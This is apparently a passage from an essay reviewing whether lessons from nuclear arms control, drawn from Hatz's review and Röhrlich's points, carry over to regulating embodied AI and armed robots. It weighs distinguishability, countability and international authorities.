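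Her defence is persuasive up to a point, but if a similarity provides a model and a difference provides a warning, we can learn something from any precedent. Her review can't show whether we would learn more from nuclear history than from aviation or medicine for the same effort, because she selected works that drew lessons from the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. She also excluded works about extending existing agreements to AI-enabled weapons, which are some of the most relevant to armed robots.

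Röhrlich points out that most nuclear proliferation crises involved disagreement about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. Governments negotiated that line over many years, and they adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The critics often assume that nuclear technology, unlike AI, came with a clear line. The blurry line between a warehouse robot and a weapon is therefore a poor reason to give up early on controls.

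The critics' objections apply to robots to different degrees. The objection about generality still holds, and may be stronger, because a body would let AI do physical jobs as well. The objection about inputs is weaker, because officials can count robots and their parts but not copies of a file. The value of robots grows gradually with their number, which may help regulators, because a control that misses a few machines can still be worth having.

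Some parts of Hatz's defence therefore carry over to embodied AI better than others. The concepts carry over best, because distinguishability and conversion speed are easier to apply to a machine with a gun mount than to a language model. Some warnings need adjusting, because studies of software tend to conclude that there is nothing to count or seize, whereas robots can be counted and seized. The bolder options, such as an international authority that owned every capable robot, look weakest. Such an authority would own a large part of the world's factories and warehouses, and no robot disaster has led governments to consider one the way Hiroshima led them to consider the plans of 1946.

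The two sides also disagree less about AI that has a physical body. The aviation organization that the critics prefer as a template deals with physical machines that have registration marks, maintenance records and safety certificates. A robot could have all of these, and the safety studies in Hatz's review recommend much the same approach. The two sides disagree most about the AI model inside the robot, which can still be copied, altered and sent abroad like any other file.
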